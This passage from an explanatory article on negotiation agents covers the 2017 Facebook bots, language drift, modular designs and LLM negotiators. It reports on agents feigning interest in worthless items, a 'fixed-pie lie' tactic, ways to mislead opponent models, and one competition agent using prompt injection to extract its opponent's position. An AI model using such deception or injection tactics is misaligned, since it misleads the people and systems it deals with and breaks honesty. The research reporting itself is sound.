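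Here p is the probability the network gave to what the people wrote or chose, and α, set to 0.5, determines how much the division counts. Each dialogue provides two training examples, one from each person's side.

The imitation network wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. It had learned to predict what a person would write next, regardless of how many points that would earn. Accepting is often the most likely single reply because it can be worded in fewer ways than a counteroffer. When the network negotiated with a copy of itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the training data.

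### Learning from the score

Lewis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the network pursue points. One copy of the imitation network practised against another, in 4,086 simulated conversations. The first copy kept learning, while the second stayed frozen as imitation training had left it. After each conversation, every word the learning copy had written received a credit:

R(xₜ) = γ^(T − t) · (r − μ)

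In this formula, xₜ is the word at position t, T is the length of the conversation, r is the score the learner earned and μ is its average score so far. The factor γ, set to 0.95, gives more credit to later words, which are closer to the deal. The training objective adds up the credits of all the learner's words. Training makes words with positive credit more likely in similar situations and words with negative credit less likely.

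Suppose the learner has averaged 6 points and now earns 10. Its last word gets a credit of 4, and a word 20 places earlier gets 4 × 0.95²⁰, or about 1.4. If the talks had failed and the learner had scored 0, the same two words would have received −6 and about −2.2.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Lewis and colleagues' second addition changes how the network chooses a message and requires no further training. At each turn, the network writes 10 candidate messages. For each candidate, it then simulates the rest of the conversation five times. It can supply the other side's messages as well as its own because it learned to predict both. Each simulated continuation is a rollout, and the value of a candidate is

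R(candidate) = the average of r · p over its rollouts

where r is the score from the division at the end of the rollout and p is the probability the network assigns to that division. Multiplying by p lowers the value of a conversation that leaves the division unclear, since the two sides might then enter different deals and get nothing. The network sends the candidate with the highest value.

In the example, the network could accept the person's offer, worth 4 points, or ask for the book and the hat again. Suppose the simulated person agrees in four of five rollouts, and the fifth ends with the original offer. Leaving p aside, asking again is worth (4 × 10 + 4) / 5 = 8.8, so the network asks again. In the published dialogue, the network repeated its demand, the person gave in, and the network got all 10 points.

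### How the networks did with people

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of the network with people from Mechanical Turk. They told the participants that they were negotiating with other people, and few seemed to realise otherwise. In this table, the network's score comes first in each pair, and a failed negotiation counts as zero in the averages:

| Version | Average scores | Joint score | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average scores in agreed deals | Agreed deals that were Pareto-optimal |
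|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 and 5.8 | 10.5 | 76.5% | 6.2 and 7.6 | 66.2% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 and 5.0 | 9.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 and 7.5 | 69.1% |
| With rollouts | 5.2 and 5.4 | 10.6 | 72.1% | 7.1 and 7.4 | 78.3% |
| With both | 4.6 and 4.2 | 8.8 | 57.2% | 8.0 and 7.1 | 82.4% |

The version with both additions got much better deals than the imitation network but reached them less often, so its average over all negotiations did not rise. It averaged 4.6 points, and would have averaged about 6.1 with the imitation network's agreement rate. The people it faced lost more, averaging 4.2 points compared with 5.8 against the imitation network.

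Facebook announced that its best agent had "matched" human negotiators. The agent scored slightly more than the people it faced, but only because they did badly compared with the people in the original dialogues, who averaged 6.0 points each when negotiating with one another.

The rise in Pareto-optimal deals is also less impressive because the percentages leave out failed negotiations. As a share of all negotiations, Pareto-optimal deals fell from about 51% with the imitation network to 47% with both additions. Some of the rise may even come from excluding the failures, if the talks that broke down were the ones where a good deal was hardest to find.

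Against people, the network earned its highest average score, 5.2 points, and the highest joint score when it used rollouts without reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the network's average with or without rollouts. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless write that agents trained with reinforcement learning outperformed supervised agents in negotiations with humans. This is true of scores in agreed deals and of the network's score relative to the person's, but not of its overall average.

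### Why the simulated partner hid the problem

Against the frozen imitation network, harder bargaining looked like a complete success. The version with both additions averaged 8.3 points to its opponent's 4.2, and it reached more deals than the gentler versions:

| Version | Deals with the imitation network | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 67.3% |
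| With rollouts | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| With both | 94.4% | 57.2% |

The simulated partner copied the wording of human negotiators but not their willingness to walk away from an unfair opponent. The trained versions tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked much better on the simulated partner than on people, who often preferred scoring zero points to giving in.

The rollouts had the same flaw because the network predicted the other side's replies from the same training. In the example, the network valued a repeated demand at 8.8 because the simulated person usually gave in. If a real person would either give in or walk away, repeating the demand is better than accepting 4 points only if the chance that they give in is above 40%.

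The version with both additions also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated people and probably made matters worse. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network had picked up a pattern in the human dialogues, where such words usually came at the end and the other person rarely went on bargaining. The network may therefore have learned to use them to get its own offer accepted.

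People might give in more often under other conditions. The participants thought they were facing a person, and Sanfey's experiment suggests they might have accepted more from a program. There was also little money at stake. In the original data collection, workers earned $0.15 per dialogue, plus a $0.05 bonus for a maximum score. If the test paid the same, a person who walked away from a poor deal lost no money.

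### Drifting away from English

A partner that kept learning might have learned to resist, but Lewis and colleagues froze it because the conversations diverged from human language when they updated both agents. Researchers now call this language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a gradual loss of grammar and meaning in agents that train only to complete a task.

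In one conversation, an agent called Alice kept producing variations of "balls have zero to me to me to me", and an agent called Bob answered with lines such as "you i i i everything else".

This could happen partly because the credit formula rewards a word for the points that follow, whether or not the word makes sense in English. With a frozen partner, the learner's messages still have to work on a network that learned from people. When both agents learn, they can adapt to each other instead. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of an agent that repeats "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) explains that two agents learning together may settle on habits specific to that pair.

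Besides freezing the partner, Lewis and colleagues ran one imitation update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. This kept the learner's English close to the original. They measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among when it predicts what a person wrote. Perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

Bob and Alice may have developed a usable code, but the evidence is thin. A Facebook spokesperson said that conversations like theirs sometimes still ended in deals, according to *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), an Atlantic article reprinted by Nextgov. Lewis and colleagues published no scores for the drifted agents, so nobody can check the later claim that their language was more efficient than English, though Alice's long repetitions hardly look efficient. In Language Log's *balls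 have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), the linguist Mark Liberman compared the exchange to Google Translate's output when users gave it nonsense.

### Does drift still happen?

Later researchers tried to prevent drift while still training for results. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that adding a reward for fluent English only partly works, because words can form fluent sentences while losing their original meanings. Lu and colleagues instead copied the agent, trained the copy on the task for a while, and then had the original imitate the copy's output. They repeated this with a new copy each time. In a translation game, the method reduced drift and improved task performance.

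A large language model later played the books, hats and balls game against itself without falling into gibberish. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the rules but no human negotiations to imitate. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself and then trained on the dialogues that scored above average. After ten rounds, its agreement rate had risen from 6.8% to 96.4% in self-play and from 13.3% to 76.5% with people.

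Both sides changed during this training, as they did in the 2017 experiments where the language drifted. The model's vocabulary shrank, but people could still negotiate with it. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for drift to develop, or that better language models may resist it. They attribute nearly all the gain to more completed deals, not better bargaining. Self-play still overstated how often the model would reach deals with people.

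Drift has since reappeared in the reasoning text that language models write before they answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers sets no upper limit on drift, while imitation training does. They trained three small models on school mathematics and had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning. For two of the three, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. The third, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no extra drift.

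These models drifted without a partner, so drift does not require two agents that adapt to each other. A frozen partner helped limit drift in 2017 because it had to respond to the learner's messages, but nothing similar constrains reasoning that only the model uses.

Sullivan and Koller also proved that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest average reward a model can reach. The proof does not show how much a practical limit would lower that reward, and they have not yet tested this in experiments. If the reduction is large, keeping a trained negotiator's English readable could mean accepting lower scores.

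### The story of the secret language

The idea that the bots had their own language came from Facebook. In its announcement of June 14, 2017, the company wrote that when researchers updated both agents, "the agents developed their own language for negotiating". The Atlantic published the exchange between Bob and Alice later that month, and Fast Co. Design retold the story in July.

By the end of July, many news outlets were presenting this as an emergency. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), a rebuttal from the same week, recounts that The Sun asked whether machines were taking over and that the Australian broadcaster Seven News called it an "artificial intelligence emergency".

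The claim of a shutdown has some basis, because the researchers did stop some experiments. Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that they stopped because the bots weren't using English words as people do, and the researchers wanted bots that could talk with people. They then used established techniques to encourage proper English and continued the project. A Facebook spokesperson gave a similar account in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, adding that the private language was affecting the study's parameters.

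Batra objected to describing this as a shutdown of AI. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) quotes a post in which he wrote that, by that standard, every AI researcher shuts down AI whenever they stop a job on a machine. He also pointed out that researchers had for decades been publishing work on agents that invent languages.

Lewis denied there had been any panic. He and Batra had an interest in calming the public, but the June announcement, published six weeks before the alarming headlines, supports their account. It described the drift and both remedies as ordinary details of the training method. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) later added a correction that the researchers had not acted out of fear, but "shut down" remains in the headline.

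There is also no sign that the bots were trying to keep a secret. They received no reward for hiding anything from people or for writing good English. The paper does report that some agents feigned interest in worthless items, but they did so in plain English.

A similar scare followed in early 2026, when AI agents on the social network Moltbook appeared to discuss setting up private channels. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, argues that these agents were probably imitating science fiction and the way people talk online. They were no longer learning, whereas Bob and Alice changed their language during training because nothing in their reward discouraged it. One researcher investigated three viral screenshots of Moltbook posts and traced two to people marketing messaging apps. The third showed a post that did not exist.

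## Is it better to separate strategy from wording?

In the 2017 experiments with books, hats and balls, reinforcement learning adjusted every word the network wrote. This can damage the network's English, because the same parameters control both its grammar and its bargaining. Adjusting every word also makes it hard to tell which choices led to a good deal. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) point out in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* that a conversation can easily run to hundreds of words, each chosen from the whole vocabulary.

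The human dialogues in that game contain 2,719 different words, so an agent that writes three messages of eight words makes 24 choices, each from about 2,700 words. If the agent instead picked one of 50 plans for each message and then put the plan into words, reinforcement learning would have to adjust only three choices, each from 50 plans.

### Plans learned from what happens next

In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, by Yarats and Lewis (2017), the network learns its own plans. "I need the hat" and "you can have everything else" share no words but ask for much the same deal. For each collection of items, the network sorts messages into 50 groups. During training, it tries each message in every group and keeps the group that best predicts the reply and the final deal. This prediction doesn't use the message's wording, so messages with the same effect tend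 to end up in the same group.

One network then learns to choose a plan, and another learns to put it into words:

P(message) = the sum over all plans of P(plan) · P(message | plan)

Each probability also depends on the conversation so far. Reinforcement learning changes only P(plan), so the part that writes English does not change after imitation training.

Plans also make rollouts more useful. Ten candidate messages may all be rewordings of one demand, so simulating the rest of the conversation for each reveals little. Starting from different plans lets the agent compare different proposals, which raised the average score from 7.81 to 8.41 against an opponent without rollouts.

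Yarats and Lewis also tested their agents in 1,415 dialogues with people on Mechanical Turk. With rollouts, the agent with plans scored 7.45 and a word-by-word agent scored 6.99. Without rollouts or reinforcement learning, they scored 5.42 and 5.30. Looking ahead helped much more than separating plans from words. People rated the language of the agents with plans slightly higher in every version. Yarats and Lewis do not report how many negotiations ended in a deal, so it is unclear whether their agents drove people away as the 2017 agents did.

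### Choosing the move before the sentence

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, wrote the list of possible moves by hand. They collected 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over real Craigslist listings. In one, a seller lists a television at $275 and the buyer has a private target of $192. The buyer suggests $150, and an agent playing the seller would reply in three steps:

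1. A parser with simple rules turns the buyer's message into a coarse dialogue act, here propose(150).
2. A manager, which sees only the acts so far and the scenario, chooses the next act, such as counter(245).
3. A generator finds a sentence that someone used at a similar point in another conversation and fills in the price.

As in the BOA architecture, a designer can replace one part and keep the others. He et al. tried managers that imitated people, managers trained with reinforcement learning, and a hybrid that imitated people's choice of dialogue act but set prices with a hand-written rule. The rule sets the price halfway between the two sides' current prices and rejects any offer below the agent's limit.

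Utility in this task is 1 at a side's own target and 0 halfway between the two targets. If the television sells for $225, the buyer gets about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. The agents got these results with people, who rated from 1 to 5 how human their partner's behaviour seemed:

| Agent | Average utility in agreed deals | Negotiations ending in a deal | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, word by word | −0.32 | 75% | 3.0 |
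| Imitation, dialogue acts | 0.06 | 84% | 3.3 |
| Imitated acts with price rule | 0.23 | 75% | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, word by word | 1.00 | 31% | 1.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, dialogue acts | 1.00 | 22% | 2.8 |
| People | −0.07 | 91% | 4.3 |

Reinforcement learning on words made the agent's language so repetitive that three sentences made up 81.6% of its messages. With reinforcement learning on dialogue acts instead, the agent still wrote sensible sentences, but it would not change its price, and most people gave up negotiating with it.

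Training scored a failed negotiation as −1. On that scale, the agent trained on acts with reinforcement learning averaged about 0.22 × 1.00 − 0.78 = −0.56 with people, while the one that only imitated acts averaged −0.11. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the agent do worse with people on the objective it was trained to maximize. As in 2017, the simulated partner used in training had given in more readily than people do.

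The price rule worked better because it made small compromises. A similar hybrid did well at dividing books, hats and balls, where it scored 5.2 points, reached a deal in 72% of negotiations and got a human-likeness rating of 4.2. Separating strategy from wording helped here mainly because it let He and colleagues write a sensible strategy by hand.

### Learning the moves as hidden variables

A hand-written list of moves suits haggling over a price, but a more complicated conversation may need moves that nobody thought to list. Zhao and colleagues let the network learn the moves as ten hidden variables with 20 possible values each, which allows about ten trillion combinations. As with Yarats and Lewis's plans, reinforcement learning adjusts only the choice of values, not the wording.

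The agent with hidden variables and a word-by-word agent each negotiated with a simulated partner. After reinforcement learning, the word-by-word agent used only five different messages in all its test negotiations, down from 109. It had learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball until the partner yielded. The agent with hidden variables went from 58 different messages to 202, and its tactics included asking what the partner wanted and trying different offers.

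All three teams trained agents with reinforcement learning on the books, hats and balls game, both with and without the separation:

| Study and partner | Agent | Average score | Deals | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, people | Words | 2.9 | 33% | Human-likeness 1.7 |
| | Dialogue acts | 3.3 | 38% | Human-likeness 2.8 |
| Yarats and Lewis, people | Words | 6.01 | not reported | Quality 3.52 |
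| | Learned plans | 6.26 | not reported | Quality 3.60 |
| Zhao and colleagues, simulated partner | Words | 7.61 | 86% | Perplexity 8.23 |
| | Hidden variables | 7.27 | 87% | Perplexity 6.14 |

Separation improved the language in all three studies. Its effect on scores and agreement was small, and in Zhao and colleagues' test the word-by-word agent scored slightly higher. The study by He and colleagues may also overstate the benefit, because they trained their word-by-word agent without the regular imitation updates that had kept the 2017 agent's English from degrading.

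### Improving the practice partner

None of these designs fixes a practice partner that gives in too easily. In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) tried to improve the partner during training. Their agents exchange dialogue acts instead of sentences. After a batch of negotiations, the method selects those where the learner's moves were least likely under the partner's model. An expert then takes over the partner's side and plays each one to the end, and the partner retrains on the results. If the learner starts repeating an unfair demand, the partner can learn to refuse it.

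In tests with 101 people, the resulting agent got better terms for itself than one trained with a mixture of reinforcement learning and imitation. It also reached more deals, and more Pareto-optimal ones, than an agent trained with reinforcement learning alone. But all the agents scored less than the people they faced.

The expert in these experiments was another imitation agent, not a person. It was trained on the full set of human dialogues, while the learner and its rivals started from a less varied subset. Some of the learner's improvement may therefore come from indirect access to better data. Kwon and colleagues estimate that 50 people could supply 500 annotations in ten minutes, but they left human annotation for later work.

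### Do the words matter at all?

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) separated offers from words in a different way in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*. Their agents learned to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries without human examples. They could send formal proposals, which bound the sender if the other side accepted, and non-binding strings of symbols that had no meaning at first. Economists call such non-binding messages cheap talk. When the proposal channel was closed, the agents still made proposals but could not see each other's.

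Some pairs were self-interested, with each agent rewarded for its own items. Others were prosocial, with both agents rewarded for the sum of the two scores. These are the average shares of the highest possible joint reward:

| Agents | No communication | Messages only | Proposals and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Self-interested agents gained nothing from messages alone and mostly repeated a single symbol. Prosocial agents developed a code in which one agent revealed its item values and the other worked out the best division. Given their messages, a separate network could identify the second agent's item values 81% of the time, compared with 25% for self-interested agents and 20% by chance.

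The result fits the theory of cheap talk, in which a listener has little reason to believe a sender who would gain by misleading the listener. The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* reports a similar failure among self-interested agents in other games. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated encounters could help, because agents could then punish a partner whose words did not match its offers.

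Prosocial agents have no conflict of interest, so their success is more like teamwork than bargaining. The self-interested agents had to invent a language while competing, whereas people who haggle in English already know what the words mean, so the agents' failure doesn't show that talk is useless in ordinary negotiation.

### Prompted language models

Large language models removed much of the original reason for separating strategy from wording, because they write fluent English without training on negotiation dialogues. A designer can now describe a strategy in a prompt. In an international competition whose results appeared in 2025, 253 people from over 50 countries wrote such prompts, and the organisers ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents.

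A language model rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals and did better on all the main measures, including how the opposing agents rated the negotiation. When dominant agents reached a deal, they claimed more value for themselves but created less value for the two sides together. These are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better instructions in other ways.

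The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages to make the opposing model reveal its position. Its opponents' ratings placed it in the bottom 4% of all agents. The prompt with the best combined results instructed its agent to analyse its goals, price limits and opponent at length before negotiating, and to hide this analysis from the other side. That agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. It used a single model but still settled its strategy before writing to its opponent.

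### Does a classical strategy help a language model?

Fluent models can still bargain badly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models identified the other side's preferences early and accurately but did not reliably use this knowledge to get better deals. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that language models reached a deal in 98.9% of supply chain negotiations, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, against 1.25 for a Bayesian benchmark. After losses from delay, they kept 66.2% of the possible gains, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark.

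One remedy is to let a formula set the price and use the language model only for the wording. *AgreeMate* (2024) had already put language models into a modular design like He and colleagues'. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) uses Faratin and colleagues' older concession curve. Its program, acting for a broker who hires trucks, raises its offer from a minimum price towards a target. It sets the pace, the e of the earlier formula, to 3 divided by the percentage gap between the two prices, so it concedes early when the gap is 1% (e = 3) and holds out when the gap is 7.5% (e = 0.4).

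The target may change during the talks when the market moves, and the new curve might then give a lower offer than the broker has already made. To avoid lowering its offer, the program finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer and continues from there. If its last offer is above the new target, it stays at that offer.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with a language model of 20 billion parameters that set its own prices, against the same five kinds of scripted trucking company:

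| Broker | Negotiations ending in a deal | Share of the price range saved in agreed deals | Retracted offers per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 64.4% | 0.690 | 0 |
| Language model | 69.6% | 0.642 | 2.64 |

If a failed negotiation counts as zero, both brokers saved about 0.44 of the range. The formula got better prices, but the language model reached deals with 32.9% of the hardliners, compared with 4.4% for the formula. The model's prompt had no instruction against retracting offers, so a better prompt might have prevented many of the retractions.

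The formula broker in this test used message templates instead of a language model. The experiment therefore shows that a formula can replace a model's pricing with little loss in results, but it didn't test whether having a model word the offers improves them. The design offers some protection against prompt injection because the part that sets prices never reads the other side's messages.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for specialised strategies. It tested nine language models in a simulated freight market, where each also had to compete with other programs for partners. The language models did significantly worse than the two strongest programs without a language model in 32 of 36 comparisons, and significantly better in none. But they were open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, well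 behind the best models of late 2026. One, a version of DeepSeek-R1, failed mainly because it ran too slowly on the researchers' computer. The best, Llama 3.3, had the highest average profit of any agent buying transport, although its lead was not statistically significant.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that an external price generator takes strategic choices away from the model, and trains the model itself instead. Some models may not need the generator. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the best frontier model opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to close, a strategy much like those earlier designers wrote by hand. It achieved both the largest share of the gains and the highest deal rate.

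Separating strategy from wording makes a language model's prices more predictable and easier to check, but there is little evidence that it helps the model earn more. A direct test would have the same model bargain with people, setting its own prices in half of the negotiations and only wording a formula's offers in the other half.

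## Do negotiating agents deceive, and does it pay?

Negotiating agents can't see each other's preferences, so each can misstate its own. Much early research on groups of programs assumed the agents shared a goal, according to the 2026 award citation for *Rules of Encounter* from IFAAMAS, the foundation behind the AAMAS conference. That research had no need to consider lying. *Rules of Encounter*, by Rosenschein and Zlotkin, dropped the assumption and worked out when a lie would benefit the agent that told it.

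### The postman who hid a letter

Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, look for rules under which selfish agents have no reason to lie. In their example of postmen who swap letters before setting out, whether the postmen have a reason to lie depends heavily on the rules.

Suppose Adam and Ben each have one letter for a house a mile north of the post office and one for a house three miles south. Working alone, each would walk 2 + 6 = 8 miles to deliver his letters and return to the post office. They agree to divide the letters so that the product of their savings is as high as possible, so one goes north and saves six miles while the other goes south and saves two. A coin toss decides who goes where, so each saves four miles on average.

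Suppose Adam hides his northern letter, so he seems to need only the six-mile trip south. Going south would then appear to save him nothing, so the rule sends him north. He delivers the hidden letter while he is there, walks two miles and saves six. Ben saves two.

A lottery with adjustable odds reduces the gain from lying but doesn't remove it. If the lottery decides who goes north, Adam's lie gives him a 75% chance of the short trip. In the other 25% of cases he has to go south and then make a secret trip north, eight miles in all. He walks 3.5 miles on average and saves 4.5.

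Rosenschein and Zlotkin's remedy is an all-or-nothing lottery, in which one postman delivers everything and the other stays at home. Hiding a letter lowers Adam's chance of carrying the whole load from 50% to 37.5%, but whenever Ben carries it, Adam still has to go out secretly to deliver the hidden letter.

| Rule | Adam's average saving if honest | If he hides the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed division, with a coin toss for ties | 4 miles | 6 miles |
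| Lottery for the two trips | 4 miles | 4.5 miles |
| All-or-nothing lottery | 4 miles | 3.75 miles |

Adam could also invent a letter. If the letter doesn't exist, Ben will find out when the lottery assigns him the whole load and he asks for it, so a large enough penalty makes this lie unprofitable. A decoy is safer because Adam can produce it, perhaps by writing it himself. Suppose he adds a decoy for a house a mile along a third road. His own round now seems to be ten miles, and the all-or-nothing lottery gives him a 60% chance of carrying everything. Even if he skips the false address, he walks 4.8 miles on average and saves only 3.2.

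*The case of the lying postman* reports the general results for lotteries. An agent can gain by hiding letters, but it never gains by using decoys if the roads form a tree, with only one route between any two places.

### Lies that no rule removes

Agents have more room to lie in other settings. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) studied agents that rearrange blocks, where one agent's goal can obstruct the other's. They found that some lies about goals benefit the agent that tells them.

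An all-or-nothing lottery wouldn't help the buyer and the supplier in the running example, because neither can take over the other's role. Suppose they report their preferences to a mediator who chooses the Nash point. As in the earlier example, a rival quote worth 0.5 would move that point to low/fast/short, so a buyer that invents such a quote gets 0.9 instead of 0.6.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem*, argues that there is no principled way to get rid of liars when utilities are hidden, and that a designer could at best hope for a bargaining rule that minimises what a liar gains. It adds that many real bargains are repeated, so people who exploit the other side's ignorance too often can expect distrust or attacks on their reputation.

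### Four worthless books

In theory, then, a negotiator can gain by lying about what it wants. Lewis and colleagues believed that their 2017 networks, trained first on human dialogues and then on their own scores, had learned to do this. They found "numerous cases" in which a network asked for an item that was worthless to it and later gave the item up as if making a compromise. They published one such dialogue, about four books, two hats and a ball:

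| | Each book | Each hat | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the network | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Value to the person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The network opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball would not give them anything. The network replied that it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person agreed. The network got all 10 points available to it, and the person got 6.

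The first proposal would have given the person only 2 points, so the second looked like a large concession. But the network got 10 points under either proposal, because both gave it the two hats.

The person made the only literally false statement in the dialogue, since the ball was worth 2 points to them. The network asked for the books but never said that it wanted them or that they were worth anything to it.

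### Was it deception?

Lewis and colleagues had reason to expect deception. The people in the training data were generally honest, so a network that only imitated them would rarely produce a misleading message, but a network that plans for points can choose an unlikely message if it leads to a better result. The researchers concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design", and noted that deceit requires forming hypotheses about what the other side believes.

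Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) use the finding in *AI Deception*, a survey of cases in which AI systems learned to mislead. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. This definition avoids the question of whether a network has intentions, but it still requires that the system regularly cause false beliefs in the listener.

The published evidence does not establish that negotiating agents deceive or that deception pays. Lewis and colleagues did not report how often the networks, or the people in the training data, feigned interest. They also did not test what a network represented about the other side's beliefs.

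A simpler explanation for the request for the books is that the network had learned to open by asking for nearly everything, as people often do. Its score was the same whether it got the hats alone or the hats and the books, so nothing in its training discouraged it from asking for worthless items. When the person refused, giving up the books was the obvious next step, because it was the only concession that lost it no points.

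The planning method also supports the deception interpretation less than it might seem to. The network generated the ten candidate messages itself, so planning could select a misleading message only if the network was already fairly likely to produce it. The network also predicted the other side's replies from the conversation and its own item values, so it wasn't simulating a partner with separate values who could be misled about the network's.

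None of this rules out deception. Reinforcement learning could have made requests for worthless items more common because they led to better deals. Researchers could test this by running the network on the same scenarios before and after that training and counting these requests. They could then remove the opening request from some conversations and see whether the person still agreed to give up the hats.

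Another test is to measure what the listener comes to believe. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) does this with language models. In one example, two countries negotiated over a shared river. Country A, which the researchers had prompted to deceive, cared most about irrigation but led Country B to think that hydropower mattered most to it. Because Country A phrased its claims cautiously, the conversation scored only 0.2 on a count of false statements and 0.35 on a general deception rating. It scored 0.72 on a measure of how far Country B's beliefs were from the truth. The same measure would suit the 2017 dialogue, in which the network may have misled the person without making a false statement.

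### Lying to people

In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) analysed how an agent could gain as much as possible from lying to a person while still seeming fair, and found clear benefits. Their most useful tactic was the "fixed-pie lie", in which the agent claims to have the same priorities as the person it is bargaining with.

Suppose the buyer in the running example claims to share the supplier's weights, which put the warranty first, and then proposes low/fast/short. It seems to be sacrificing the warranty, the issue it cares about most:

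| Deal | Value to the supplier | Buyer's apparent value | Buyer's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| low/fast/short | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| low/slow/short | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The low/fast/short deal looks like an even split, while low/slow/short, the true Nash point, looks unfair to the buyer. A supplier who cares about fairness might therefore gladly accept low/fast/short. LyingAgent, the top scorer in ANAC's 2017 league against people, used this tactic.

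People also have to decide whether they want an agent to lie for them. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) ran three studies of which tactics people endorse. Earlier work had suggested that people are fairer when negotiating through an agent than in person. Mell and colleagues found that this depends on experience, and that bad experiences made people more willing to endorse deception. They could induce this change by having people negotiate with an agent designed to treat them badly. A tough agent might therefore do well in one negotiation but lead the person it faced to tell their own agent to lie in the next.

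Language models that lie more than their opponents seem to do slightly better. *PieArena* (2026) examined 3,270 negotiations between language models that ended in a mutually beneficial deal on several issues. Each additional lie per message, relative to the opponent, was associated with a share of the gains that was 3.23 percentage points larger. Differences in lying were usually smaller than that, and a difference of one standard deviation was associated with a share about 1.9 points larger. Agents with a better reputation than their opponents got a smaller share, by about 1.8 points for a difference of one standard deviation.

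These are correlations, although the analysis accounted for differences between models and scenarios. They also exclude failed negotiations, so they do not reflect any deals that lying prevented.

### A league for misleading opponents

ANAC's 2026 main league, as Aydoğan and colleagues had announced, was meant to explore counter-measures as well as deception.

ANAC's rules illustrate the idea with a basket of apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart's preferences are the reverse. If both are honest, Anna might take the cherries and Bart the bananas, with the apples split equally. But if Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, she can present giving them up as a concession and ask for all the apples and cherries in return. Bart thinks he has won the fruit they both wanted most. Lewis and colleagues saw the same trick in the dialogue about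 the books, except that Anna knows what Bart wants and plans the pretence.

In the league, agents exchanged only structured offers, so they had to mislead through their bids. An agent's score in each negotiation had two parts:

score of A = (u − r) / (highest u − r) + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

The first part is A's gain over its reservation value r, as a share of the highest possible gain. The second is A's share of one extra point. τ(A) measures how accurately A estimated B's preferences, and τ(B) how accurately B estimated A's. The organisers calculated both from d, the Kendall rank correlation between the estimated and true order of the deals, which they converted to a number from 0 to 1 with τ = (1 + d)/2.

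Suppose A's estimate of B's preferences has a correlation of 0.6 with B's true preferences, and B's estimate of A's preferences has a correlation of −0.2 with A's true preferences. These convert to 0.8 and 0.4, so A gets two thirds of the point and B gets one third.

Under the formula, an agent can gain as much by modeling its opponent accurately as by misleading it. Only the ratio of the two accuracy values matters, so doubling its own accuracy has the same effect as halving its opponent's. An agent that never tried to mislead could still take most of the extra point if its model was much better than its opponent's. That point is worth as much as the best possible deal, and the agents split it even when they reach no agreement.

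### Fooling a frequency model

ANAC's *ANL 2026 League Tutorial* gave entrants three sample agents to build on, and two of them use a frequency model. Such a model rates an issue as important if the other side's offers on it don't change, so an agent can mislead an opponent that uses one by holding firm on an issue the agent doesn't care about.

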